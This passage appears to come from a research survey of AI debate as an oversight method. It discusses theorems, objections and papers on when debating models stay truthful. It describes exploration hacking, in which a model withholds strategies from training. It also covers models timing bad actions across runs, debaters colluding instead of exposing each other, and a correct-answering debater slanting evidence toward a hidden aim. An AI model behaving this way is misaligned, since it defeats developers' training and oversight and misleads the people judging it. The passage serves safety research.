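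But an agent that can choose when to misbehave could average one bad action per run by acting perfectly in 99 runs and taking 100 bad actions in the next. The resets and continued training are meant to prevent this coordination. A debate protocol that makes honesty the best strategy on every question would also help more than one that only limits average errors, because the agent couldn't concentrate its errors in one run.

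The case covers only settings where a few bad actions do little damage before the next round of training. If a single action could be catastrophic, later training would come too late to prevent the harm.

### Strategies that a model never tries

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries. A model might deliberately avoid a strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. For instance, Bob could never use a strong counterargument because he doesn't want people to learn about it.

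Suppose Bob never checks for lie 2 in the invented game. Alice tells that lie and earns 2 in every round. Because her reward is steady, the developers may conclude that training has reached an equilibrium.

Complexity theorems can't rule this out, because they compare strategies by their payoffs and don't describe which ones a model will try. In 2025, Buhl called the lack of evidence against it a major gap and listed several ideas for closing it. Developers could sample many attempts from a model they trust and record the highest reward, which the trained model should at least match. They could also freeze Alice and continue training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back, but this is weaker evidence if Bob is a copy of the same model and holds back too.

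Buhl is still optimistic, partly because developers would only have to show that the model isn't passing up much reward, which is a clearer problem than defining or detecting a hidden plan. But this helps only if the reward favours the truth, since a model that explores more can also find more ways to fool a bad judge.

The theorems assume that each debater pursues only its own reward, but the debaters might cooperate. Their rewards add up to zero, so two copies of the same model that cared about their joint reward would gain nothing by exposing each other.

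### Whether one side must be truthful

Chen and colleagues, who designed the single-prover protocols for robust computations, object that debate needs two equally capable models with the right incentives. They are particularly worried that it also needs one of the models to be truthful.

Some protocols don't need debaters of equal ability. Doubly-efficient debate still works when the liar is far stronger than the honest debater. In Li and colleagues' protocol, an ordinary program can sometimes do Bob's job, in which case developers don't have to rely on a second AI system being honest. The objection applies more strongly to prover-estimator debate, where Bob needs computing power comparable to Alice's and must not know much less than she does.

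Debate is supposed to use rewards to make the debaters truthful. This answers the objection only if training works, and the evidence that it does is much weaker than the evidence for the theorems.

The single-prover protocols don't depend on incentives, but they work only for tasks that a company can already describe step by step. Debaters, by contrast, can develop their argument as they go.

### Correct verdicts and hidden aims

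Buhl defines honesty as giving correct answers. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that a debater can meet this standard and still pursue an aim of its own. Suppose Alice is debating whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. She can prove this in many ways. If she also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance, she can choose true evidence that suggests poor maintenance was the cause.

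Holland and colleagues analyse this in the doubly-efficient protocol for experts who disagree. An honest Alice can only estimate how likely each answer is, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors. She can use this tolerance to shift her estimates slightly to serve her other aim. No single shift is large enough for Bob to challenge, and the verdict stays about as reliable as before. But over a long debate, the shifts can convey a lot of information about something the judge never asked about.

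They propose letting Bob also challenge Alice's average error over many rounds. Averaging over 100 rounds reveals a persistent shift about ten times smaller than checking one round does. But the referee then has to estimate the true probability for each of those rounds, and a single estimate can take millions of human answers. Holland and colleagues say this limitation applies only to the strategy they studied.

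The objection doesn't contradict the theorems, which guarantee only correct verdicts. How much it matters depends on what people do with the arguments. If developers use only the verdict as a training reward, a slanted argument has little influence on them. The objection matters more for the research agent's papers, because people read them and decide what to work on next. Buhl also worries about papers that are true but subtly misleading, since a debate about whether each statement is true might not catch them.

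### Debaters who have to learn what convinces the judge

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that research on debate should focus on learning instead of worst-case complexity. They doubt that even a superhuman AI system could solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When AI systems seem to solve such problems, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein structures, it is probably because they have learned which cases occur in nature. This is a good argument against relying on the PSPACE theorem, but a weaker one against the newer protocols, which already limit honest debaters to feasible computation.

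In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters don't know in advance how the judge decides. They see only the verdicts, never the correct answers. The researchers count how often Alice answers wrongly.

In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly. Alice picks an answer and one of two arguments. With one argument, the judge reaches the correct verdict whatever Bob replies, while with the other, Bob's reply decides the verdict. Alice doesn't know which argument is which, so she starts at random and changes her choice only when she loses.

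She has a 1 in 4 chance of starting with the wrong answer and the argument that leaves the verdict to Bob. If Bob gives in, she wins every round and never changes. In 1,000 rounds, this leads to at least 250 wrong answers on average. If he always argues against her, she gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average.

If Bob only minimises his worst-case losses, he has no reason to prefer arguing, because in the worst case Alice is always right and has the better argument, so he loses every round anyway. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose that debaters minimise regret, which for Bob counts only the rounds he could have won. Ordinary training may already avoid this problem, because it rewards Bob for the debates he wins.

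They also give an example in which debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake, while opponents who minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong half the time. For all but one of the questions, everyone knows the right answer but not which argument will convince the judge, so Alice can be right and still lose. The remaining question is easy because the judge's first verdict reveals the answer. Cooperating debaters only need to remember that answer, whereas opponents try to win arguments.

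Irving and colleagues made the debaters opponents because developers can't directly reward a model for giving correct answers if they don't know the answers themselves. Lechner and colleagues suggest that training with cooperating models deserves more attention, but their cooperating debaters already have the goal of giving correct answers.

Their results on mistaken judges apply even to debaters who cooperate. In one example, the debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average if the judge is always right. If the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts on average, the debaters give at least 150 wrong answers, however they play. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answers apart from some errors, and the learner's error rate can approach the error rate of this feedback, but the debaters' error rate may never get that close to the judge's.

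The damage from wrong verdicts depends on how hard the judge is to learn. If the best cooperating debaters, playing without randomness, can limit themselves to d mistakes with a reliable judge, then k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. Lechner and colleagues give a method that keeps the average number of mistakes below 16 × k × d. For d = 10, that limit is 160 mistakes for each wrong verdict.
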